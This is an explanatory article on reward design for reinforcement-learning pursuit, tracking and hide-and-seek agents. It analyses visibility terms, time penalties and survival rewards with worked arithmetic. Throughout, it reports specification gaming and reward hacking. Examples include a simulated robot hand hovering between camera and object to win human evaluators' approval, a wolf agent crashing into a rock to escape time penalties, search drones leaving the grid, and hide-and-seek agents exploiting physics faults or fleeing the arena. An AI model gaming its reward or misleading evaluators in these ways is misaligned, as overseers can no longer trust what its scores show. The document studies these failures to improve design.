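Eagle's entry in the table is an inference from the description of its simulator. The simulator finds the bounding box by projecting the target's outline into the image, and the description includes no check for whether a tree blocks the view.

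### Paying for an unbroken track

Pothuri, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Approach to Efficient Vision-based Active Tracking of a Flying Target*, trained one drone to follow another at a distance of 8 metres. They began with two terms, each worth at most 1 point per step:

$$R_a = \exp\left(-\alpha_1\frac{u}{\sqrt{w^2+h^2}}\right), \qquad R_t = \exp\left(-\alpha_2\lvert d - d^*\rvert\right)$$

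The first rewards alignment, with $u$ as the target's distance from the centre of an image $w$ pixels wide and $h$ high. The second rewards keeping the desired distance $d^*$. Together, they report, these terms "led to premature convergence", meaning that training settled early on a mediocre policy. They then added a third term,

$$R_c = \frac{1}{\exp(1-2x)}, \qquad x = \frac{n}{n_{\max}},$$

where $n$ counts the steps of continuous detection so far and $n_{\max}$ is the length of a full episode, 500 steps in training. The payment grows from 0.37 per step at the start of a track to 2.72 at the end of a perfect episode, more than the other two terms combined can pay.

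An interruption can therefore greatly reduce the reward. An unbroken track of 500 steps earns about 590 points from the third term. If the count restarts after a miss, one missed detection halfway through cuts the total to about 320. A miss can happen even when the drone flies well, because the count depends on an image-recognition program that rejects any detection below 75% confidence. The policy also receives only the last five observations, which don't show whether the current track has lasted 10 steps or 400.

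The finished policy followed the target for a median of 700 steps out of 1,000, against 600 for a conventional controller, on manoeuvres like those in training. It also kept to the desired 8 metres, while the conventional controller's median distance was 9. But this compares two kinds of controller, and Pothuri and colleagues give no figures for the policy without the third term. Their statement that the term was needed is the only evidence that it cured the early convergence. The formula above for the distance term can never be negative, yet they describe the plotted values as dropping below zero, so the reward in the code may differ from the published one.

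### A hider rewarded for staying out of sight

*Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct comparison of training with and without a visibility term, although it trained the agent being chased rather than the pursuer. The simulated hider had to avoid a seeker in a square arena 14 units wide, with obstacles to hide behind. Only the hider learned, whereas both sides learned in OpenAI's better-known hide-and-seek experiment from the same year. The hider saw a 120-degree first-person image and could move forward or backward, turn left or right, or stand still. It moved at 2 units per second and the seeker at 1.5.

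The seeker followed a fixed rule. If it could see the hider, it moved straight toward the hider. If not, it went to the hider's last known position and then visited a list of waypoints in order. Every episode began with the two facing each other, sometimes with an obstacle between them, and ended when they touched or after 1,000 steps.

The basic hider received 0.001 points for each step it survived and lost 1 point when caught. A second version also received 0.001 for each step in which the seeker couldn't see it and lost 0.001 for each step in which the seeker could. Chen and colleagues trained further versions with a hider that could accelerate to higher speeds, and with a seeker that visited places at random.

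They also examined what each network had learned by fitting a simple classifier to predict, from the activity in its middle layers, whether the seeker could see the hider at that moment. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy, with the result for an untrained network in brackets.

| Hider | Never caught | Average survival (steps) | Predicting its own visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 45.36% | 500 | 75% (64%) |
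| Basic, with visibility term | 18.56% | 236 | 95% (66%) |
| Faster | 34.02% | 526 | 78% (60%) |
| Faster, with visibility term | 32.99% | 406 | 63% (60%) |
| Basic, against a random seeker | 22.68% | 277 | 95% (65%) |

At normal speed, the hider with the visibility term was caught far more often, even though its network carried much better information about whether it was exposed. At the higher speed, the escape rate hardly changed, but average survival fell by 120 steps and the network's information about whether the hider was exposed got worse.

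The term did change behaviour. The basic hider mostly turned its back on the seeker and ran in full view. The faster hider without the term approached the seeker face to face and retreated when it got too close. With the term, the faster hider followed the seeker from behind, where it could watch without being seen. This worked no better than the face-to-face approach, although it looks like a clever way to hide.

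One possible reason the slower hider did so badly is that running in plain sight, the strategy the basic hider depended on, gives no net reward. While the seeker can see it, the hider gains 0.001 per step for being alive and loses 0.001 for being visible. The reward can therefore favour a hider that gets caught over one that escapes. A hider that runs in view for all 1,000 steps and escapes totals zero, while one that stays hidden for $n$ steps and is then caught totals $0.002n - 1$, which is positive after 500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the capture counts for less because it comes late, and the hidden hider does better after only about 180 steps.

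It's also possible that the learner got stuck. Without discounting, a hider that survives 236 steps can earn at most 0.47 points for staying out of sight, less than the one point it loses when caught. Escaping in plain view would then have been better even under the visibility reward. Scoring the basic hider's episodes with the visibility reward, as in the earlier test for stuck learners, would distinguish between the two explanations.

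Chen and colleagues attribute many of the captures to the network's lack of memory. A hider behind an obstacle usually can't see the seeker, and this network had no record of where the seeker had been. Hiding could be a much better strategy for an agent with memory.

The gap between 45% and 19% is too large to blame on luck in the test episodes. The published percentages all fit 97 episodes (the paper says 100), which gives 44 escapes against 18 for the basic hider and 33 against 32 for the faster one. Luck in training can't be ruled out, because Chen and colleagues give one result per version and no spread between training runs. Runs with an identical reward can end very differently, as the earlier grid experiments showed. Similar variation may explain why, in one version, the faster hider escaped less often than the basic one, although extra speed should only help.

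All the versions with a visibility term also gave it the same weight and faced the same seeker rule on the same map. A hiding place that fails against a seeker touring fixed waypoints might work against another opponent. The result is good evidence that a sensible-looking visibility term can accompany much worse performance, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The term wasn't necessary for a network to represent its own visibility, since the hider that faced a random seeker reached the same 95% without it.

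### Could watching beat catching?

The opposite risk for a pursuer is that it keeps the target in view and never attacks. With the coefficients published by Louette and colleagues, perfect watching earns 0.02 points a step and loses 0.004 to the time penalty. Over the full ten seconds, or 250 steps, the pursuer earns 5 points for watching and loses 1 for time, a net gain of 4, compared with 10 points for a capture.

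The table includes discounting and a third option, in which the pursuer watches the target almost to the end and then catches it. It leaves out the approach reward, which would add at most 2 points for closing in.

| Behaviour | No discounting | $\gamma = 0.99$ (open arena) | $\gamma = 0.999$ (walled arena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches for 250 steps, no catch | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Catches at step 50 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 10.3 |
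| Catches at step 249 | 14.0 | 2.3 | 11.3 |

With a visibility coefficient of 0.02, a pursuer never gets more reward from watching alone than from a certain capture. Under the earlier condition for waiting versus finishing, the coefficient would have to rise to about 0.06 in the walled arena, or 0.12 in the open one, before watching gave a pursuer more reward than catching the evader at step 50.

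In the walled arena, though, a late catch scores about a point more than an early one. Each step of delay reduces the capture bonus by only about 0.01, because the discount factor is higher, while perfect watching earns 0.016. To benefit from waiting, the pursuer would have to keep the evader within roughly 15 degrees of the camera's axis, and a 6% risk of crashing while it waited would wipe out the gain. The policy also has no clock, only its memory of earlier images. Louette and colleagues report how episodes end but not how long captures take, so their results can't show whether any pursuer delayed a capture.

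Risk also changes the first comparison. Suppose an attack at step 50 ends in either a capture or a crash. In the walled arena, watching for the whole episode then scores higher than attacking if the attack succeeds less than about 65% of the time. The approach reward lowers this threshold slightly. The trained pursuers hit the wall in 35 to 40% of episodes, so their overall odds of success were close to the threshold. But many of those crashes probably happened on the way through the gap, when the evader was out of sight and watching was not an option. The comparison depends on the risk of attacking an evader already in view, which is likely to be lower. With a faster evader or a more cluttered arena, the same coefficient would leave a smaller margin before watching scored higher than attacking.

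### Exploits that happened and exploits that designers feared

No experiment described so far caught a pursuer watching instead of attacking. It is a failure that the arithmetic predicts under some settings.

Another anticipated exploit is pointing the camera at a hidden target. The flag in the pursuit drone's reward rules this out, and Louette and colleagues don't report training a version without the flag. The two tracking rewards that ignore obstacles, from Luo and colleagues and from Devo and colleagues, allow the exploit, but neither project reports a tracker that used it. The exploit is hard to use on a moving target, because the target soon moves away from the part of the wall the tracker is facing.

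Researchers have observed an agent exploiting the viewpoint in a grasping task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to pick up an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The human evaluators approved. Their judgements trained a reward model, and the robot then trained on that model's scores. Krakovna and colleagues list the case as specification gaming caused by inaccurate feedback.

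A flat image contains little information about depth, so a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around it. If the evaluators approve of both, training reinforces whichever is easier, and hovering is easier than grasping. The robot could therefore learn to hover without any notion of deceiving anyone. A second camera at the side would have shown that the hand wasn't holding the ball.

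| Exploit | Status |
|---|---|
| Watching the target and never catching it | anticipated |
| Watching first and catching at the last moment | anticipated, from the calculation above |
| Pointing the camera at a target behind a wall | anticipated, and blocked by a line-of-sight flag |
| Putting a hand between the camera and the object | observed, with human evaluators |

The problem in the observed case applies to any visibility term computed from an image. An image-recognition program may report a large, centred target when the target is distant but magnified, or when the camera is pointed at a poster of it. A simulator avoids this by using true positions, but a robot learning in the real world usually has to rely on the image.

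### What drone racing did with the term

Racing drones have the longest record with rewards for looking at something, in their case the next gate on the course. Swift, the system that Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its reward combined progress towards the next gate, smooth control and a crash penalty with the perception term

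$$r^{\text{perc}} = \lambda_2\exp\left(\lambda_3\,\delta^4\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the camera's axis and the centre of the gate, and $\lambda_3$ is negative so that the reward falls as the angle grows.

Swift's policy receives an estimate of the drone's position and speed instead of images. A separate program computes this estimate from motion sensors and the camera. The estimate drifts in fast flight, and sightings of the gates correct it, so pointing the camera at the gates helps the real drone. In the simulated tests, however, the errors that Kaufmann and colleagues added to the estimate didn't depend on where the camera pointed. A policy trained under such conditions gains nothing from looking at the gates unless the reward favours it.

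The term was weak enough to leave the drone some freedom. Human pilots turned to face the next gate earlier than Swift did. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift had learned to fly some manoeuvres using its other sensors, while people are used to keeping the gate in view.

*Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation* (2024) replaced the position estimate with images and kept the reward for keeping the gate in view. Its weight is 0.025 per step, against 0.5 for each metre of progress, so a perfectly aimed camera earns as much in one step as 5 centimetres of flight. A drone could still collect this reward for a long time by hovering in front of a gate, but it loses nothing by making progress, because it can look at the gate while flying towards it and another gate always follows. In a pursuit, the agent stops earning the reward for watching the target once it catches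 it.

Other work dropped the term. *Dream to Fly* (2025) trained a policy directly on camera images without any reward for looking at gates, and the drone learned to face them anyway. With extra gates in the scene, the drone divided its view more evenly between the real gates and the extra ones, which is consistent with it looking for whatever helped it work out its position. *SkyDreamer* (2025) also left the term out and reports that its policy still pointed the camera at the gates.

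This is probably because a policy that depends on its camera already flies worse and makes less progress when it looks away, so an extra reward adds little to what it learns from the task. No one has tested this in isolation, since these systems differ from Swift in their learning algorithms as well as their rewards, and the 2024 system kept the extra reward even though it flew on images.

The term is still in use. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) rewards a drone for turning towards the next gate, partly so that it sees the obstacles in between. *Vision-Guided MPPI for Agile Drone Racing* (2026) uses a similar cost in a planner, which compares many possible paths during flight instead of following a learned policy. If the gate still leaves the view during a hard turn, the planner continues with the last gate shape it stored.

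Designers of pursuit agents can't simply copy the decision in racing to drop the visibility reward. Louette and colleagues point out that a racing drone's next gate rarely leaves the camera's frame, whereas an evader regularly does. The gate also stays in the same place while it is out of view. Their pursuer flies on images and keeps a visibility reward, and nobody has yet published results for the same pursuer trained without one.

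## Time penalties and rewards for surviving

A pursuer that earns a small reward at every step for watching its target has less reason to hurry, so designers usually add a time penalty. Most of these penalties are small and constant. *Aeolus Ocean* (2023), a simulator for self-steering boats, spreads a penalty of 1 point over a full episode, as Louette and colleagues do, and gives 3 points for reaching a waypoint. The penalty encourages speed, but it also makes ending the episode in any way, including by crashing, more attractive.

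### What a time penalty adds to discounting

Discounting already favours a quick catch, and some projects add no separate reward or penalty for time. *SCoUT* (2026) trains teams on a standard grid pursuit benchmark and leaves its per-step "urgency reward" at zero. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) also accounts for time through discounting.

One reason to add a time penalty is that discounting gives the agent less incentive to finish quickly as γ approaches 1. A designer who raises γ so that the agent will take long detours can use the penalty to restore that incentive.

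Discounting and penalties also treat failure differently. Under discounting, a crash hurts less the later it comes, so the agent does best to put it off. Under a penalty, the agent can save points by crashing early. Suppose an episode ends after $n$ steps with a final payoff $E$, which is $+R$ for a catch and $-K$ for a crash, and every step costs $c$. The return is

$$\gamma^n E - c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} \;=\; \gamma^n\left(E + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\right) - \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

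The last term is the same whatever the agent does. A constant penalty therefore has the same effect as a bonus of $c/(1-\gamma)$ for ending the episode in any way at all. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 0.05, that bonus is 5 points. A catch worth 10 becomes worth 15, and a crash that costs 3 becomes a gain of 2. (A 200-step limit reduces the bonus to 4.3 at the start of an episode, because the penalties would stop at the limit anyway.)

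### Cancelling the reward for staying close

The toy seeker's bonus of 0.2 per step made idling worth more than a catch. Suppose it now gets that bonus only when it is near the target. A time penalty of 0.12 per step reduces its net reward there to 0.08 per step. Delaying the catch increases its total reward only if the net reward is above 0.10 per step, so the seeker should now catch the target as soon as it can.

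But a seeker that hasn't found the target gets the time penalty without the bonus. Over 200 steps it loses 10.4 points after discounting. If hitting a wall ends the episode and deducts 5 points, a seeker with no prospect of a catch scores higher by hitting the wall immediately. The designer has to make a crash deduct more than 10.4 points, or lower the bonus so that a smaller time penalty can cancel it.

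### Penalties that grow

Some designers make the penalty grow with each step, which penalizes long chases more heavily relative to quick catches. For example, a constant penalty of 0.1 per step and a growing penalty of 0.001 times the step number both total about 20 points over 200 steps, ignoring discounting. A seeker that catches its target at step 50 loses 5 points under the constant penalty but only 1.3 under the growing one. However, most of the growing penalty falls late in the episode, so a seeker that expects to fail can gain by crashing until later. If the penalty for a crash is 5 points, such a seeker gains by crashing at any time up to step 150 under the constant penalty, and up to step 173 under the growing one.

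In other designs, the penalty grows with the time since the agent last saw the target. *Target-Following Double Deep Q-Networks for UAVs* (2021) uses an exponential function of the number of consecutive steps without a sighting. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), the penalty rises linearly to a maximum, at which point the episode ends. A single sighting resets the count, so this design encourages the agent to regain sight of the target without penalizing it for a long chase.

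Ending the episode also caps the total penalty at roughly half the maximum penalty times the number of steps allowed. The fixed-wing paper notes that its heavier penalties can make the reward negative even while the interceptor is closing in. An interceptor in that position could gain by losing the target and not finding it again before the episode ends, unless losing it carries a large enough separate penalty.

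### The wolf that ran into a rock

The best-known case of an agent choosing a quick ending is a wolf in a simple computer game, which became a popular story on the Chinese web in 2021. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, gives the scoring. The wolf got 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 point for running into a rock and 0.1 for every second.

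The designers trained the wolf for 20,000 iterations and found that it was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to run into a rock, which killed it and stopped the time penalty. Many people on Weibo saw their own burnout in the wolf's behavior, and one compared the wolf to workers who give up on promotions they will never get.

Suppose a chase lasts 20 seconds and succeeds with probability $p$. It costs 2 points in time and earns $10p$ on average, while an immediate crash costs 1. The chase is better when

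$$10p - 2 > -1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > 0.1.$$

For a chase of $\tau$ seconds with a penalty of $c$ per second, the general condition is $p > (c\tau - K)/R$.

| Settings | Chasing beats crashing if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original scoring, 10-second chase | 0 |
| Original scoring, 20 seconds | 0.10 |
| Original scoring, 30 seconds | 0.20 |
| Original scoring, 60 seconds | 0.50 |
| Original scoring, 110 seconds | 1 (never) |
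| 60 seconds, rock costs 5 | 0.10 |
| 60 seconds, time costs 0.02 a second | 0.02 |
| 60 seconds, sheep worth 100 | 0.05 |

These figures assume that a successful chase takes as long as a failed one. If a successful chase takes 20 seconds and a failed one runs to a 60-second limit, the threshold is 0.36 instead of 0.50. The rock may also take time to reach. If it is 5 seconds away, the wolf loses 1.5 points in total by crashing, and the threshold for a 20-second chase falls to 0.05.

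An untrained wolf probably catches a sheep much less than one time in ten, so crashing into the rock is its better option. As it crashes more often, it gets less practice at chasing, so its success rate has little chance to improve. But a wolf skilled enough to catch the sheep in nine chases out of ten would average +7 points from 20-second chases, compared with −1 for crashing.

The wolf's objective was probably sound by the earlier test for a stuck learner, because skilled hunting scores higher than crashing unless chases are very long. ChinAI nevertheless calls the wolf a misspecified system, meaning that the designers asked for the wrong thing. In a Bilibili video, the designer, who goes by Sdust, instead blamed the failure mainly on too little training and said that the wolf did learn to catch sheep after more iterations. If crashing had been the best policy under the scoring, more training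 should have made the wolf crash more reliably. The scoring still helped create the trap, because without the time penalty an untrained wolf would lose nothing by wandering and would have no reason to prefer the rock.

The case is not well documented. ChinAI summarises a translated article from the Chinese outlet xinzhiyuan, and no code or technical paper for the game seems to be public. The summary doesn't include the length of a chase, the wolf's success rate before or after the extra training, or the number of training runs. Sdust's explanation implies that the scoring stayed the same, but this isn't stated outright.

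### Drones that left the map and an arm that hit pillars

A better-documented case has nearly the same structure. Castanares, de Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *DSSE*, built a simulator in which drones search a grid for a shipwrecked person. In early experiments, a drone lost 1,000 points for leaving the grid and about 2,000 for searching to the end without finding the person, and the drones learned to leave immediately.

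If finding the person is worth 4,000 points, as in one of the paper's examples, searching is better than leaving only when it succeeds more than one time in six. The best policy may therefore have been to search here too, but Castanares and colleagues raised the penalty for leaving to 100,000 points instead of training for longer. They also say that a collision between drones must carry a larger penalty than failing to find the person, or the drones would learn to crash. The penalties in the paper's text follow this rule, with 2,000 points for a collision and 1,000 for failure, but its summary table lists 100,000 for both.

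The simulator encourages speed by shrinking the reward for a find as the episode goes on, rather than by imposing a time penalty. This avoids the wolf's problem, because delay reduces the value of a find but does not increase the penalty for failure, so an agent that expects to fail gains nothing by ending the episode early. The amounts are uncertain because the examples don't match the published formula. A find at step 100 of 500 earns 4,000 points in the examples but 8,020 under the formula, and a find at step 480 earns 200 in the examples but 420 under the formula.

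A robot arm may have had the same problem. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach a point behind two pillars that it couldn't see. The arm lost 0.05 points plus the distance to the goal in metres at each of up to 100 steps, and 0.2 points for a collision. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and an arm with no extra penalty for approaching the pillars ended up colliding every time.

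With these penalties, the arm loses as much for a collision as for four time steps, while it loses at least 5 points over a full episode without success. Hao describes the collapse only as a failure to learn, and it has another plausible cause. The straight line from the start to every goal passes through a pillar, so an arm that simply followed the distance reward would also have collided. Hao's solution works for either cause. In the main experiments, the arm could pass through the pillars and lost 0.2 for each step inside one, so a collision no longer stopped the other penalties. With that change, the arm reached the goal without touching a pillar in 92.5% of test episodes.

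But the arm passed the pillars with an average clearance of only 9.6 millimetres. When Hao increased their radius from 30 to 55 millimetres, its safe success rate fell to 9.5%. A penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar increased the clearance to 47.9 millimetres and kept the rate at 89.4%, but made the path about 19% longer. Raising the collision penalty to 5 or 10 helped much less reliably. Hao attributes the tight paths partly to the time penalty, since a collision penalty doesn't reward leaving more room than is needed to avoid a collision. All the reward variants kept the time penalty, so its share of the effect is unknown.

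### Paying an agent to survive

A reward for each step survived is a time penalty with the sign reversed, so giving $s$ points per step has the same effect as a penalty of $s/(1-\gamma)$ for ending the episode, however it ends. This suits an evader whose only task is to avoid capture, because the designer wants it to stall. In *Pursuit-Evasion for Car-like Robots with Sensor Constraints* (2024), the evader's reward is the exact opposite of the pursuer's. The evader earns points for every step and every metre of distance, plus a large bonus when time runs out.

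Stalling becomes a problem when the evader also has a destination to reach. *OGR-MARL* (2026) simulates a boat that escapes from a port by crossing its eastern boundary, which ends the episode. Suppose a designer gave such an evader 10 points for escaping and a small reward for each step survived. With the toy example's settings and 150 steps left, if the survival reward exceeded 0.13 a step, the evader would do better by dodging until time ran out than by escaping. This threshold is the same as for a seeker rewarded for closeness. If each extra step carried a 1% risk of capture, the threshold would rise to about 0.21.

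The clearest observed case of stalling comes from a simulated one-legged hopping robot in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017). The robot got a reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying alive. With no discounting and no information about the time left, one version learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

The rescue drones also get a point for every action, which Castanares and colleagues intended as an incentive to explore. A drone that moves back and forth between two cells earns these points too, but 500 of them matter little compared with the thousands it gets for finding a target.

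### What should happen when time runs out

For the hopping robot, the outcome depended on discounting and on how the time limit was handled. Pardo and colleagues argue that the right way to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task.

A rescue drone with a fixed battery life has a real deadline. For such tasks, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* recommends including the remaining time in the agent's observation, because the best action can depend on it. In the paper's simplest example, an agent can stay where it is for 0 points or jump into a trap, which earns 1 point but loses 1 point at every later step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't tell when the last step is does best by never jumping.

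An agent with a clock may also take more risks near the end. In another of their tasks, a car stuck behind a queue can wait, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a fatal collision. With the clock, the car learned to adjust its overtaking to the time left. A pursuit drone trained this way might lunge in the last second of a hopeless chase, which would do little harm in a simulator but could destroy a real drone.

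Other limits exist only so that the simulator can start again from a new position. Here Pardo and colleagues recommend that the learner treat the last state as if the episode continued. Many algorithms learn from a target that combines the latest reward $r$ with an estimate $\hat v$ of the return from the next state $s'$, which researchers call bootstrapping. The target should be

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{after a real ending, such as a catch or a crash} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time runs out} \end{cases}$$

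With this rule, the hopping robot trained on episodes of 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps. Under a 300-step limit that counted as a real ending, a version with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out and fall over.

The rule also affects the time penalty. At γ = 0.99 and 0.1 points per step, a hopeless search that never ends has a total discounted penalty of 10 points from any moment onwards. If a 200-step limit counts as a real ending, the penalty is 8.7 points from the start but only 1 with ten steps left. A critic that doesn't receive the time as an input can't distinguish these situations, so it learns an average of the two. Treating the limit as an interruption removes the inconsistency, but the expected penalty for a lost pursuer is then the full 10 points, and the penalty for a crash must be larger than that to deter crashing.

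Pardo and colleagues also tested a gridworld with a penalty of 1 per step and a 200-step limit, using a learner that reused stored experience. When the learner treated the limit as a real ending, a larger store badly slowed its learning. With the correction, it learned much faster and the size of the store hardly mattered. Agents that ignore these issues with time limits often still perform fairly well, for instance because they rarely reach the limit or their observations contain clues about the time. In recent pursuit work, *OGR-MARL* counts running out of time as one of three endings and gives each pursuer the normalised episode time, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for a real deadline.

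### How large the penalty should be

The two risks, loitering and crashing, set a lower and an upper limit on the time penalty. Let $m$ be the largest reward per step for being near the target or having it in view. A prompt catch is better than a late one if $m - c$ is below $R(1-\gamma)$, and waiting out the clock is better than crashing if $K$ exceeds $T$ steps of penalties. Together, these give

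$$m - R(1-\gamma) \;<\; c \;<\; \frac{K(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^{T}}.$$

Without discounting, the upper limit on $c$ is $K/T$. When the learner treats the time limit as an interruption, the upper limit becomes $K(1-\gamma)$. A distance penalty counts as part of $c$ for the upper limit, because it also stops when the episode ends. If the reward includes a penalty for running out of time, or a negative potential like the one that rewarded agents for stepping into lava, $K$ must be large enough to offset that too. When the lower limit is above the upper one, no time penalty can prevent both failures, and the designer has to change $m$, $R$ or $K$.

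*Multi-agent navigation based on deep reinforcement learning and traditional pathfinding algorithm* (2020) gives a simpler rule: the time penalties over an episode should total no more than the reward for arriving. The paper uses a penalty of 0.0001 per step and an arrival reward of 1, so an episode can last up to 10,000 steps. The rule keeps a late arrival worthwhile but doesn't account for crashes, which cost 0.5. In an episode longer than 5,000 steps, an agent that can't arrive would lose less by crashing early.

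The next table applies the undiscounted upper limit to the cases above.

| Agent | Cost of a full episode without success | Cost of ending it early | Is the early ending cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.1 per second | 1 | yes, in any episode over 10 seconds |
| Rescue drones, early version | about 2,000 | 1,000 | yes |
| Robot arm, if collisions end the episode | at least 5 | 0.2 | yes |
| Boats in *Aeolus Ocean* | 1 (time penalty only) | at least 3 | no |
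| Pursuit drone of Louette and colleagues | 1 (time penalty only) | 10 | no |

All three agents that broke the rule learned to end their episodes early. But people may have heard of the wolf and the rescue drones only because those agents failed so visibly.

For the pursuit drone, $R$ and $K$ are both 10, $m$ is 0.02 and $T$ is 250. In the open arena, where γ is 0.99, any penalty from zero to about 0.11 satisfies both limits, so the published penalty of 0.004 is safe. In the walled arena, where γ is 0.999, the penalty should be between 0.010 and 0.045, so 0.004 is too low, which is why a late catch there scored about a point more than an early one.

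A penalty of 0.02 would fix this in theory, because perfect watching would then earn nothing. But it would also encourage the drone to take more risks, and the drone already hits the wall in more than a third of its episodes. Suppose the drone can't see the evader, has 200 steps left, and can make a dash that ends at once in either a catch or a crash. With the published penalty, the dash is worth trying if it succeeds more than 46% of the time. With a penalty of 0.02, that threshold drops to 32%. Keeping the 0.02 penalty but doubling the crash penalty to 20 would raise the threshold to 55%. A crash penalty of 100 would raise it to 88%, and the drone might then rarely risk flying through the gap.

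## When pursuer and evader both learn

The safe ranges for time and crash penalties depend on how often the pursuer succeeds, which changes during training as the evader learns. For Louette and colleagues' drone, dashing was better than hanging back only if the dash succeeded more than 46% of the time. If the evader improves until such dashes succeed only 30% of the time, the pursuer does better to hang back, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

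Designers accept this complication because a pursuer that trains against a fixed evader mostly learns how that evader behaves. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained three simulated drones against an evader that followed a fixed rule for steering away from its pursuers. The drones caught that evader in 65% of episodes but caught the best learned evader in only 3.5%. In self-play, both sides learn, so each trains against an opponent that keeps changing.

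### Why a learning opponent finds the flaws

Against a scripted evader, a flaw in the reward matters only if the pursuer happens to find it. When the evader also learns, its training is a second search for flaws, because it reinforces whatever makes the pursuer fail, whether that is a clever dodge or a gap in the rules. If the pursuer can learn a counter, the evader loses its advantage and both sides have improved. But a fault in the reward or the simulator may have no counter, and then the evader keeps using it.

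The weakness can also lie in the opponent's controls. Devo and colleagues tested an existing tracker, AD-VAT+, against a target that had learned to escape. The tracker couldn't move backward and turn at the same time, and judging by the recorded episodes, the target had learned to take advantage of this. This worked much less well against their own tracker, which could do both at once. A real target could exploit the same limitation, so the discovery was useful.

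### Six strategies from one score

OpenAI's hide-and-seek game is the best-known example of such an arms race. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

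An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each of the other 144 steps, the team rewards are

$$r_{\text{hiders}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if every hider is hidden} \\ -1 & \text{if a seeker sees any hider} \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{seekers}} = -\,r_{\text{hiders}}$$

An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square gets a reward of −10. The reward has no terms for boxes, ramps or distance. Visibility is the basis for scoring this game, whereas in *Visual Hide and Seek* it was an extra term in a game about avoiding capture.

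Six strategies emerged from this score:

| Strategy | Episodes of training | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | from the start | hiders flee and seekers follow |
| Fort building | about 25 million | hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| Ramp use | about 100 million | seekers bring a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| Ramp defence | about 110 million | hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
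| Box surfing | about 380 million | seekers ride a box to the fort and jump in |
| Surf defence | later | hiders lock every box before building |

To surf, a seeker brings a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves, taking the box with it, because agents in this simulator can push themselves along even when they aren't standing on the ground. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage.

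The episode counts are approximate. Baker and colleagues also report that their standard model took 132 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach ramp defence. Progress also depended on varied arenas. Without walls, only four stages appeared. In one-against-one games without walls, only two appeared, and the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields.

The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all.

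### Reward hacking, simulator faults and good play

Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists four behaviours that surprised the researchers:

- Seekers surfed on boxes.
- In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a box and ran away endlessly.
- Hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air.

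The paper confirms the surfing and the running, and adds that the hiders who ran away shielded themselves with their boxes. OpenAI's posts from September 2019, which The Sociable quotes, confirm the launching. The evidence for ramp removal is weaker, because the paper mentions only in general terms that agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics. However, a simpler version of the game penalized agents for taking objects outside, which suggests that the designers had seen this happen.

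One way to separate the causes of these behaviours is to imagine the same game with perfect physics. Surfing and launching would disappear, because they depend on flaws in the simulator. Running away with a box would still work, and would still earn the hider a point per step, even though it had stopped playing the game. That is reward hacking, because the designers wanted a contest inside the arena but the score didn't require one. Building a fort would also still work, but that is what a good hider should do.

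| Behaviour | Type | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Building forts, locking ramps at the edge | good play | none needed |
| Running away with a box | reward hacking | −10 for leaving the 18-metre square |
| Surfing on a box | simulator fault | hiders learned to lock the boxes |
| Launching off a wall | simulator fault | no patch reported |
| Forcing ramps out of the arena | simulator fault | in the simpler version, a penalty for taking objects outside |

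Surfing is the hardest to classify. A surfing seeker finds the hiders, so it fully meets the game's objective. But surfing doesn't meet the designer's goal if that goal is to produce skills that would also work for a physical robot. Baker and colleagues count it among the six strategies and also list it among the unwanted exploits.

To reliably stop a hider from running away, the penalty for leaving must also outweigh the gain from staying hidden, which is 2 points per step compared with being seen. A hider would recover a one-time 10-point penalty in five steps, but a 10-point penalty at every step outside would always exceed that gain. The paper doesn't specify which it used.

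Researchers can't detect any of these faults from total reward, because a team can gain points by exploiting the physics as well as by becoming more skilful. Baker and colleagues warn that reward is a poor measure of progress in such games because it can't show whether both sides are improving or neither is.

### A strategy that survived every patch

Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which two seekers earned 3 points for each of 50 food pellets they collected, and three hiders lost the same amount. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort over the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes.

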